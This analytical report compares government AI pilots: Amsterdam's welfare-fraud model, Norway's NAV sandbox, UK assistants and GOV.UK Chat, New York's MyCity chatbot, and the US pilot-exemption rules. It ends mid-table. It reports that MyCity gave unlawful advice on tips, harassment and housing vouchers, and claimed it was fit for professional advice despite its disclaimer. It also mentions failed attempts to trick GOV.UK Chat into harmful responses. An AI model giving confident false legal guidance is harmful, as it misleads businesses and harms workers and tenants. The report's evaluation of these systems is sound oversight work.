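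Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the correction itself. He argued that equal error rates for migrants as a whole could hide worse treatment of migrant women, and that correcting for that could still hide worse treatment of migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. He also doubted that a city could legitimately use people's past behaviour to judge what they would do next.

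Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members feared another scandal. He may be right, but the council had no power to stop the project. Elected city councillors had little influence either. They learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt they were "being informed" rather than asked.

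### The bias reverses in live use

From June to August 2023, the city ran all of the nearly 1,600 incoming applications through Smart Check, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that parents were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, a bias the city had not checked for.

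A correction can work on test data and fail on new applicants because it depends on the mix of people in the test. In this invented example, the original model wrongly flags 40% of applicants with several addresses, 20% of those with an earlier benefit claim and 5% of everyone else. The correction lowers the rate for applicants with several addresses to 20% and changes nothing else. Each row covers 1,000 people, and nobody belongs to two categories.

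| Applicants | Several addresses | Earlier claim | Neither | Wrongly flagged, original model | Wrongly flagged, corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data, Dutch | 100 | 300 | 600 | 130 | 110 |
| Test data, non-Dutch | 300 | 100 | 600 | 170 | 110 |
| New, Dutch | 100 | 500 | 400 | 160 | 140 |
| New, non-Dutch | 200 | 200 | 600 | 150 | 110 |

In the test data, the correction removes the whole gap. Among the new applicants, more of the Dutch have an earlier claim and fewer of the non-Dutch have several addresses, so the original model would have treated the two groups almost equally. The correction still lowers the scores of people with several addresses, who are more often non-Dutch, so Dutch applicants are now 27% more likely to be wrongly flagged.

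Nobody has shown that this is what happened in Amsterdam. Chance may also have contributed. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean it wrongly flagged 18.3% of them. A gap at least that wide would arise by chance about one time in 13.

The model flagged too many applicants because the city had trained it on a group in which most cases deserved investigation, so the cut-off of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse considers this easy to fix by raising the cut-off, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

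The journalists' two accounts differ on human review, which affects what the city could learn. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse reported that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse is right, the city could check the live results only against its caseworkers' earlier record.

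### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city's government, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. He explained a few months later that an algorithm with "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The team had also become uneasy about further tests with real consequences, because it could not rule out that the model discriminated. De Koning and others still wanted about 12 more months to refine the model.

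The journalists describe no numerical stop rule for Smart Check, but the team had named two criteria in advance, fairness and better performance than caseworkers. The team had also known since the first tests that the project would end if they could not correct the bias. This made it harder to present the results as a reason to continue, as French legislators did with theirs.

The case fits part of the candour prediction, since staff found the faults themselves and the city stopped on its own evidence. But they were not shielded from public scrutiny. The city had listed Smart Check in a public register before the pilot, and journalists already had its documents. The current *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists three impact assessments and gives September 2023 as the end date. Fear of blame gave a politician a reason to end the pilot, although it is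 supposed to make officials hide failures.

None of the three assessments could have shown the reversal of the bias, because it appeared only when the corrected model was used on new applicants. A careful reader might have predicted from the training data alone that the model would flag too many people. The city could have detected the reversal without harming applicants by repeating its earlier test. It would have run the corrected model on new applications while caseworkers made the real decisions, and compared the results before investigating anyone the model flagged.

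In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, algorithmic fairness researcher Hilde Weerts says that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred". That is a good reason to test on real applicants, but a weaker reason to act on the results before checking them.

### Half a million euros and no agreed lesson

The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. That comes to roughly €330 for each application in the live pilot. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

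The people involved drew different conclusions:

- Bodaar said the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again, and that it had perhaps been unfortunate to start with one of the most complicated systems.
- Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased.
- Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council was not surprised by the result, and said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too.
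- De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

The weakest part of the outcome, which Berkers has identified, is that Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed the report it promised on human bias in its welfare process. The pilot produced rare evidence about caseworkers' errors, but the city acted only on the evidence about the model.

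### What Norway's sandbox offered NAV

Datatilsynet set up its sandbox in autumn 2020 to help public bodies and companies develop AI that respects privacy. NAV's project ran from spring to autumn 2021. According to Datatilsynet's *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), NAV arrived with an almost finished tool and its own thorough legal assessments, so the work was more a quality check than joint development.

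The tool concerned a meeting that Norwegian law requires when someone has been on sick leave for 26 weeks. The employee, the employer, NAV and usually the doctor discuss how the person can return to work, unless the meeting is "obviously unnecessary". NAV has to decide by week 17 whether to call one. It suspected it was calling too many, and wanted a model to predict whether the person would still be off sick. In an early design, a NAV adviser would see the prediction, three factors pointing to a longer absence and three pointing to a shorter one before deciding.

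The regulator offered legal advice and discussion, and invited the equality ombud to consider which groups needed protection from biased predictions. It did not suspend any data protection rules. Its English summary, Datatilsynet's *NAV*, states that the conclusions were neither binding decisions nor prior approval, and that participants could ignore the advice. NAV remained legally responsible throughout. The EU AI Act's sandboxes, by contrast, can protect participants from fines.

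Advice could help cautious officials even without an exemption. In a presentation on why it joined, NAV described lawyers who "don't dare" and technologists who could not handle the law, and hoped that the sandbox would give them a safe place to test their views. Under the candour prediction, this benefit comes from lifting penalties, but NAV sought it by talking to the regulator while every penalty stayed in force.

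### Lawful to use, doubtful to train

European data protection law lets a public body process personal data to carry out its official duties, but those duties must be based on national law. The more intrusive the processing, the clearer that law should be. Datatilsynet applied this test separately to using the model and to developing it.

Datatilsynet thought existing law could cover an adviser's use of the model on a current case, where NAV would process a person's data to decide whether that same person needed a meeting. To train the model, however, NAV needed the records of many people who were no longer on sick leave, including their diagnoses, past absences and free text from doctors' notes. The laws on sick-leave meetings did not clearly allow that, and Datatilsynet called the legal basis doubtful.

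The doubt about training also affected use, because Datatilsynet concluded that NAV could lawfully use the model only if it had a legal basis for developing it. Datatilsynet recommended a clear new law, with public consultation, before NAV developed the model further. This advice would have been more useful if NAV had consulted Datatilsynet earlier, since the tool was nearly ready and NAV had presumably already processed many of the records.

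The discussions also turned up problems that are easy to miss in an accuracy test:

- The length of an absence is not always a good guide to whether a meeting is needed. A pregnant woman may be off sick for a long time and still obviously not need one.
- Checking the model for discrimination might require sensitive data that the model itself did not use, which would need its own legal assessment.
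- Busy advisers might accept every prediction, so that a tool meant to support decisions would in practice make them.

NAV hoped eventually to automate the decision completely. Datatilsynet thought the law might prohibit automatic decisions to call someone to a meeting, because a person who fails to attend can, in the extreme case, lose sick pay. Automatic decisions not to call a meeting might be acceptable if people had a real opportunity to ask for one.

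The project examined NAV's planned use of the tool without a live trial, so nobody missed a meeting because of the tool. The people exposed were those whose old records had been used to build the model. Without a live trial, the project could not show how accurate the predictions would be for new cases or how often advisers would overrule them. It was a paper review, but a better one than NAV could have done alone. Only NAV could halt the tool within the sandbox, although Datatilsynet kept its ordinary enforcement powers outside it.

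### What NAV and parliament did next

It is unclear whether NAV ever put the model into use. In a later presentation, NAV cited the sandbox as evidence that AI needed legislation in new areas. NAV largely supported the government's proposed AI law in its *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025).

Norwegian legislators have dealt with the gap one agency at a time. The tax authority may use personal data to develop and test computer systems if using anonymous or invented data would make this impossible or disproportionately difficult. Justis- og beredskapsdepartementet's *Endringer i politiregisterloven og grenseloven mv. (testing og utvikling av informasjonssystemer)* (2026) lists similar powers for customs, the population register and the state pension fund, among others, and proposes new ones for the police and border control. The list is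 incomplete and does not include NAV's act. Stortinget's *Innstilling fra kommunal- og forvaltningskomiteen om Endringar i bustøttelova* covers a government proposal on how the state housing bank may test and develop its systems.

### Did the scrutiny cost too much?

Critics can argue that both projects spent years being cautious without giving the public anything better. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked about the Amsterdam project, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" Chen thinks any solution will take trial and error, and that mistakes are part of the process. If Smart Check had achieved its projected savings, it would have repaid its cost in under three months. A higher cut-off and another year of work might have produced a tool fairer than the caseworkers.

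The pilot does little to support that hope. The projection assumed a model that outperformed caseworkers, but the live version didn't outperform them. The tests also cost very little compared with the harm done by systems that governments expanded before checking them, such as those behind the Dutch childcare scandal and Robodebt. The objection is stronger against the decision to stop all work than against the testing. The city could have kept improving the model without letting it affect applications, and used it to check caseworkers for bias.

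The case against Norway's caution is stronger because less was at stake. An adviser would have used the model's recommendation to decide whether to hold a meeting, and anyone on sick leave could still have asked for one. Datatilsynet thought the model might not reach the threshold for unlawful discrimination. Swedish lawmakers have generally assumed that agencies need no special rule to test and develop systems if the processing is necessary for their work, and they have applied this assumption to social insurance. A Swedish agency with the same model might therefore have needed no new law.

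Delay also harms people on sick leave. *Navs innsats for å forhindre frafall fra arbeidslivet*, a report by Norway's national auditor, Riksrevisjonen, found that the ministry had not ensured good enough follow-up for them. Riksrevisjonen's *Bruk av kunstig intelligens i staten* (2024) reported that more than half of the state bodies it examined had no experience with AI. But it criticised weak coordination and a ministry that had not pushed for AI, so data protection is at most part of the explanation for this inexperience.

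It is still unclear whether the sandbox was worth its cost. *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen, 2023) found, largely from interviews, that participants valued the legal advice and probably could not have gained as much elsewhere, but it did not examine cost-effectiveness. It also recommended more technical expertise, faster approval of final reports and a way to follow up when a project shows that the law needs to change. By then the government had made the sandbox permanent.

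## Government AI assistants in Britain and New York

AI assistants answer questions, search documents and write summaries. The stakes are usually lower than with Amsterdam's Smart Check because a person still decides what to do with the answer, though a wrong answer stated confidently can lead someone to break the law. Since 2023 the British government has tested many assistants on limited groups of users, but it has struggled to extend the useful ones to more people. New York City opened a chatbot to everyone at once and kept it online for 22 months after journalists showed that it gave unlawful advice.

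### The Incubator for AI and the Exemplars

Britain's Incubator for AI is a team of engineers and data scientists that builds and tests AI tools for public bodies. The government created it in late 2023 and later moved it into the Government Digital Service (GDS), the unit behind GOV.UK and Verify. GDS's *The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2025) reports that the Incubator produced 22 prototypes in 12 months, 11 of which had reached the alpha or beta stage.

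The same post describes the Exemplars, AI projects sponsored by the Prime Minister in fields such as health, justice, education and planning. Officials would look for promising uses of AI, pilot them, extend the ones that worked, halt weak projects quickly and record what they learned from failures. GDS offered departments help with procurement, recruitment and security assessments rather than exempting their pilots from the rules.

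The figures below come mainly from the UK government's roadmap for digital government and the Incubator's *Insights* archive.

| Tool | Purpose | Scale of testing | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redbox | Summarises documents and drafts briefings for civil servants | More than 6,000 users | Closed, though one department kept its own version |
| Caddy | Helps advisers at the charity Citizens Advice answer questions | Trials with Citizens Advice | Closed |
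| Parlex | Searches and analyses parliamentary debates | Pilots in government teams | Closed |
| Minute | Transcribes and summarises meetings | 400 users in 22 councils | Code released for others to use |
| Consult | Sorts responses to public consultations into themes | 38 consultations in ten departments | Due to open to all central departments from 2027 |
| Extract | Turns old planning documents into digital records | User research with over 30 planning authorities | Available to every planning authority in England |

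Consult and Extract had the most informative evaluations. In the largest test of Consult, 125 reviewers checked the themes it suggested for more than 85,000 responses about changes to disability benefits. They left the themes unchanged for 73% of responses and spent only 19 seconds on each. Reviewers who see a plausible suggestion may accept it without much thought, so the 73% could overstate how often they would have chosen the same themes on their own.

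An earlier test with the Scottish government dealt with this problem better. Experts reviewed more than 2,000 responses by hand, and Consult's results hardly changed the overall ranking of themes. In another evaluation, officials still had to read all 800 responses to write their report, which limited the time saved.

Early testing of Extract suggested that it could cut a task that took staff one to two hours to under a minute, a saving of more than 98%. The later evaluation of over 400 planning records estimated that the tool would cut the total time by about half. Extract often produced a good draft, but people had to check and correct it. The Incubator published the lower estimate the same month it opened the tool to all English planning authorities.

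### Why the government closed four tools

In spring 2026 Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told a parliamentary committee that his department had closed Redbox, Caddy, Parlex and Medguard, a support tool for pharmacists. According to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026), Murray said the pilots had shown that AI could make offices more efficient. But "more modern, widely available platforms" had overtaken several of them, and the government wanted the pilots' staff to work on problems in areas such as social housing and education.

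The first reason fits Redbox well. It was a general chat tool, and by 2025 departments could buy similar products. Its 6,000 users were only about 1% of the civil service. Closing it meant the Incubator no longer had to maintain a product while large companies improved theirs much faster. The reason fits Caddy and Medguard less well, since advisers and pharmacists have specialised needs.

When the Incubator retired the original Redbox code in December 2025, the business department kept its own version and renamed it. The department had spent two years adapting that version for civil servants who handle sensitive material, according to *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026).

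### Two ways to evaluate Microsoft Copilot

One widely available alternative is Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs. Two British evaluations covered the last three months of 2024, but their designs let evaluators learn very different things.

In the larger trial, GDS arranged for 20,000 staff across government to use Copilot and surveyed them about the time it saved. On average, they estimated that it saved 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year, and 82% did not want to go back to working without it. The estimate was based on users' own judgement rather than on timed work or a comparison group.

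The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Copilot licences, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to staff chosen at random. Around 300 people agreed to let researchers analyse their data. The researchers collected diaries, held interviews, and compared people doing set tasks with and without Copilot.

- Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, although the time saved on emails was tiny.
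- They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse.
- They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately.

The department found no evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, though measuring productivity was not a main aim. Still, 72% of its users were satisfied. The groups doing set tasks were small, so the individual results are only indicative.

GDS's survey could not have revealed the Excel problem, because a user who doesn't notice a mistake will honestly report the time saved, though a colleague may spend longer than that correcting it. People can also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been about 20% faster. All three studies used tools that are now old, so they are better evidence about how to run a pilot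 than about what current assistants can do.

*HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reports that the tax authority nevertheless began its rollout in October 2025 with 32,000 licences, planned to reach 50,000 in 2026, and made staff take a 90-minute course first. The authority's own pilot had projected savings of two million hours a year. If that projection assumed 50,000 users, each would save 40 hours a year, less than half of what the cross-government survey implies. Copilot spread much further than Redbox without obviously better evidence, probably because departments already used Microsoft's software and only had to buy licences.

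### Lessons that stayed in departments

Britain's welfare department dropped at least six AI prototypes, the Guardian reported in January 2025 from documents obtained under freedom of information law. They included A-cubed, meant to help jobcentre staff advise people looking for work, and Aigent, meant to speed up disability payments. Officials described "false starts" and said it was difficult to make such systems reliable on a large scale.

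Dropping weak prototypes is a normal result of testing and much cheaper than closing a national system. But other departments benefit only if they hear what went wrong. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* quotes a 2025 finding by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the government had "no systematic mechanism for bringing together learning from pilots" and few examples of successful large-scale adoption. When the OECD tried to follow up AI projects from its earlier international reports, it also found few published updates on how the pilots had turned out.

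In June 2026, the Government Digital Service (GDS) concluded in *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* that departments could pilot AI well but that scaling up was "slow and resource intensive". Teams struggled to show value early, buy what they needed and prepare their data. They also repeatedly did similar work in parallel. GDS therefore decided to concentrate on a few large projects.

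The organisation that supported the programme produced this review, so its favourable view of the pilots needs some caution. GDS had promised in 2025 to document failures, but it gave figures for successes, such as AI summaries of more than 150,000 probation meetings, and named no Exemplar that it had halted. The review's criticism of the duplication is more convincing because it reflects badly on central coordination. That criticism also suggests that the committee's complaint still held 15 months later, even though the Incubator had by then published several evaluations and opened an online hub for sharing lessons.

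Exempting pilots from rules would have solved little of this. Simpler procurement might have helped some teams grow, but a department doesn't need permission to share what it has learned with another. Fewer, larger projects should reduce duplication but could be harder to stop, as GDS found with Verify.

#### An asylum tool that did spread

The Home Office uses an AI tool to summarise asylum interviews for officials who decide the claims. In its own pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview, and evaluators removed them from the trial. By October 2026, the Home Office was using this tool and a second one, which searches policy documents, in every asylum decision, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*.

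The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, found that spot checks had revealed more errors than the pilot had. Experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The Home Office also did not tell claimants when it had used AI to summarise their cases, which makes it much harder for them to notice a mistake and complain. The group is a critic of these systems, but one would expect a higher error rate when a tool moves from a closely watched trial to routine use.

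### The staged tests of GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers the public's questions about topics such as tax, benefits and visas. It searches the government's website for relevant passages, then gives them to a language model, which writes an answer with links. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built the first prototype in July 2023 and expanded access in stages.

| Stage | Users | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
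| Three internal phases, 2023 | Government staff | Colleagues tried to break the system, and GDS fixed the weaknesses they found |
| Small test, 2023 | About a dozen | Results were good enough to continue |
| Private pilot, late 2023 | 1,000 invited people | Nearly 70% of those surveyed found the answers useful, but accuracy was too low |
| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 people | Some reasonable questions got no answer |
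| App pilot, 2025 | 641 people | The chatbot could now ask users to clarify a question |

The Government Digital Service (GDS) reported in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that the system sometimes stated false information as fact. It also found that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Warning labels may therefore work least well on government websites, where people have the most reason to expect correct answers.

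GDS then worked on the search, the model's instructions and the filters that block harmful questions and answers. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers that failed were incomplete rather than false. The system answered 88% of the questions within its scope. During the web and app pilots, people made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into harmful responses, and all of them failed. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 170 for similar attempts.

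Some of the other results are weaker than they look. GDS says 73% of app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but it lists only 45 survey responses from the 641 people in the app pilot, and the percentages are consistent with 33 and 29 of those 45. With so few responses, the true share who found it useful could easily be anywhere from about 60% to 85%, even if the respondents were typical. GDS also said after the first experiment that it had not directly compared the chatbot with ordinary search, because its existing measures were unsuitable. Users' approval therefore cannot show that the chatbot works better than search.

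GDS made the chatbot available in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May, according to ICAEW's *Government’s AI chatbot now available for tax queries*. This limited its first public audience to app users who opted in. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users in May.

Outsiders could then check the official figures. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which helps people who cannot afford tax advice, tried the chatbot on tax questions. LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot* suggests the chatbot was less than 90% accurate, though its sample was much smaller. The first line of one answer could have misled someone who stopped reading before the qualification. In August 2026, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* still called the chatbot "experimental".

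### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York announced its chatbot for business owners on 16 October 2023 as part of MyCity, a project to bring city services together online. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023), the city called it a pilot in its beta phase but also promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 official web pages. That day, Mayor Eric Adams also published a plan to develop a framework for evaluating AI tools, so the city opened the chatbot to the public before it had the framework.

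The city did not formally exempt the chatbot from any law, but contracting for the wider MyCity project avoided some of the usual checks. New York Focus' *How Eric Adams’s MyCity Portal Became a $100 Million Question Mark* (2025) found that the city had chosen nearly all the contractors through an award process for women- and minority-owned businesses that requires no public hearings or competitive bidding.

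In March 2024 two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested the chatbot with questions a small business might ask. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) summarises the results. The chatbot wrongly said that employers could take their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, tried it for the Associated Press a few days later. The chatbot suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten.

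A business that followed this advice could have been fined, and its workers, tenants or customers would have been harmed directly. Nobody knows how many businesses followed it. Complaints were unlikely to expose the fault, because a worker who lost tips would have no reason to suspect a chatbot.

#### The decision to leave it online

Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but refused to take the chatbot down. Lincoln Daily News' *New York City defends AI chatbot* reports his argument that developers have to put technology into "the real environment" to find its faults. Real users do ask questions that developers never think of, and GDS also learned from them. But a city lawyer with a list of common questions could have found the chatbot's wrong answers about the minimum wage in an afternoon, before its public release.

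The city added a more prominent label calling the chatbot "a beta product" and told users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. The city later improved some answers and appeared to restrict the questions the chatbot would take, but in March 2025 it extended the chatbot to general city services.

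The New York City Comptroller, the city's financial watchdog, examined the chatbot in its *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The chatbot received more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025. Users rated 70 of the answers, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The technology office divided the negative ratings by all the questions asked and reported negative feedback of only about 2.25%, which treats everyone who left no rating as satisfied. The comptroller divided them by the number of ratings and got 71%, but this is not an error rate either, since annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating.

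The office and the New York City Comptroller also disagreed about the chatbot's accuracy. The office claimed more than 95%, but did not calculate this as a share of all questions. The Comptroller calculated that doing so would give 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025, and noted that the office had also left out answers it labelled "Room for Improvement". When auditors asked the same question about business rubbish twice, the chatbot first said it had no information and then gave a detailed answer. The office produced only a one-page summary of a test from 2023, and officials said they had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta.

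#### Closure under a new mayor

Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars while discussing a $12 billion budget gap. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that its foundations alone cost nearly $600,000 to build and that its running cost was unclear. If usage had always matched summer 2025 levels, that building cost would come to roughly $20 a question. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended".

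A member of Mamdani's transition team had read the newsrooms' reports and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money. The journalists who found the fault therefore indirectly helped to end the system, but only after an election and a budget shortage had given City Hall a reason to act. The audit, published a month earlier, had recommended testing the chatbot further rather than closing it.

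### Waiting too long and launching too early

GDS and New York started with similar ideas and knew about similar risks. By January 2024, GDS had published its warning that people place too much trust in a government chatbot. Two months later, at a public panel, New York's small business commissioner praised his city's chatbot for having "garnered trust". GDS confined its early errors to an invited group and disclosed them itself, which is consistent with the candour prediction, although it had no special protection from criticism. New York's officials received similar reports of errors from outsiders and defended the product.

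British caution also delayed GOV.UK Chat, which took 32 months to get from its first prototype to the app. People kept asking AI about government in the meantime. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) cites a survey in which 54% of adults said they used AI tools, up from 31% a year before. GDS says its chatbot scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, so some of these people probably got worse answers elsewhere while they waited. The delay for the office tools mattered less because officials could often use a commercial product instead.

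An early national launch would still have been a poor choice. In the first benchmark, 76% of answers met GDS's standard, and many users would have trusted the rest. But GDS followed its web pilot of 10,136 people with one of 641, when it could have kept the service open to a fixed number of volunteers and raised the limit as accuracy improved.

In New York, a beta with a cap on users, an end date and a minimum accuracy on questions about legal duties would have limited the damage while still letting the city learn. The city could have restricted the chatbot to business owners who had agreed to test it, and had lawyers check the answers before anyone relied on them.

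## The rules that exempt AI pilots in the United States and the EU

New York opened its chatbot to the public with no cap on users and no end date. US federal agencies can exempt an AI pilot from the usual risk checks only if its scale and duration are limited, but each agency decides what counts as limited. The EU's AI Act is more specific. It requires a written plan and an outside supervisor, plus a time limit and people's consent for most tests on the public. The American rules date from April 2025, while EU countries have until August 2027 to open the sandboxes the Act requires.

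### Seven practices for high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees federal agencies, set the American rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, health or public safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if an agency uses it for purposes such as identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud or allocating care in public health insurance, the field of Medicare's WISeR pilot. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong in a particular case must explain why in writing.

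Agencies that use high-impact AI must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before launch in ways that reflect real use, and plan how to reduce the risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
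3. Monitor the system for harm after launch.
4. Train the staff who operate it.
5. Keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and take account of what they say.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices. They were supposed to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply.

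### Four conditions for an exempt pilot

A pilot is exempt from all seven practices if it meets four conditions:

- It is of "limited scale and duration".
- The agency's chief AI officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- "When possible", people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed decision.
- The agency applies the minimum practices "where practicable".

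OMB does not limit how many people a pilot can cover or set a date by which it must end, and it does not require an independent evaluation or a stop rule. A three-year pilot covering 50,000 people could qualify if the chief AI officer considered that limited. The officer who certifies pilots is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and so has a reason to want more pilots.

The opt-out condition protects people least where they most need it. An agency can easily let people decline to use a chatbot, but it will rarely let them decline a fraud check. The condition also covers only people who "may interact with the AI", which arguably excludes a claimant whose file a program sorts in the background.

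There is a good case for lifting some of the seven practices. An impact assessment must set out the expected benefits, which an agency may not know until it has tried the system. Demanding that evidence first could repeat what happened at Little River in Oregon, where researchers had to prove a study harmless before they could run it. But the argument does not apply to monitoring, appeals and public comments, which would show the agency whether the pilot was working. An agency can almost always record complaints, so the fourth condition should preserve at least that much, but the agency itself decides what is practicable.

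The exemption leaves other laws in place, including those on privacy and computer security. A person harmed by a pilot would have to rely on one of these laws in court, because OMB states that its memorandum creates no rights for the public.

An agency's chief AI officer can also waive individual practices for a particular system. The officer doesn't need OMB's permission, but OMB regulates these waivers much more closely than it does pilots.

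| | Pilot exemption | Waiver |
|---|---|---|
| What it lifts | All seven practices, except where practicable | One or more practices for a particular system |
| Reason required | None beyond the four conditions | A written finding, based on a risk assessment of that system, that the practice would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical work |
| Renewal | None specified | The chief AI officer must confirm it every year |
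| Report to OMB | An entry in the yearly inventory | A separate report within 30 days |
| Public explanation | The inventory entry, without reasons for the exemption | A summary with the justification |

An agency therefore must give more reasons for skipping one practice in an established system than for skipping all seven in a pilot. The lighter paperwork would make sense if pilots were sure to be small and short, but OMB has set no limits that would ensure this.

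The Office of Management and Budget's instructions for the inventory, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, add little. They define a pilot as a use deployed "in a limited test or pilot capacity" and, for more detail, refer readers to the memorandum's paragraph on waivers instead of the one on pilots. Agencies must give a pilot's start date, but the form has no field for an end date. They have to answer questions about testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals only for high-impact systems in full deployment, so the public can find out that a pilot exists but not whether anyone tested it first.

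### What the 2025 inventory contains

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, and agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of those. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the AI uses whose stage was known were pilots or in pre-deployment. That figure combines pre-deployment systems, which agencies are still building or buying, with pilots, which may already affect decisions about people. The inventory also counts uses rather than people, so a pilot with 20 users and one with 200,000 each count once.

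Brookings found that even among fully deployed high-impact uses, more than 85% lacked some of the required details about risk. Outsiders can't tell from a blank field whether an agency skipped a test or ran it without reporting it.

Which uses count as high-impact also depends heavily on how agencies apply the "principal basis" test. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies decided 110 uses in categories presumed to be high-impact were not. That is about one for every four uses they did class as high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 32 had lost their higher-risk label, while eight had gained it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

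Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it is often hard to say whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, because most systems inform a human. Friedler thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would be harder to evade, but it would also cover many harmless tools, such as a program that summarises a file before an official reads it.

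Some of the Brookings evidence supports the argument for shielding. Technologists who had turned pilots into working systems said that explicit room to experiment from a supervisor had been important, and that White House directives had given them cover. But they and others also described problems that an exemption from risk checks does not solve: shortages of skilled staff, slow procurement and a budget process that starts a year and a half before the money is available.

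Agencies are also probably not keeping what they learn. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. OMB wants agencies to share lessons through a common online repository. Officials at all four agencies said they were not ready to do so, because their own policies did not require them to collect any lessons. The agencies agreed to change this. The report covers purchases rather than pilots, but the same gap would undermine any exemption meant to help the government learn.

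### What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when the one-year compliance period ended. FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies and read the updated inventories.

| Agency | Action around 3 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported that all the practices were in place for its one high-impact use |
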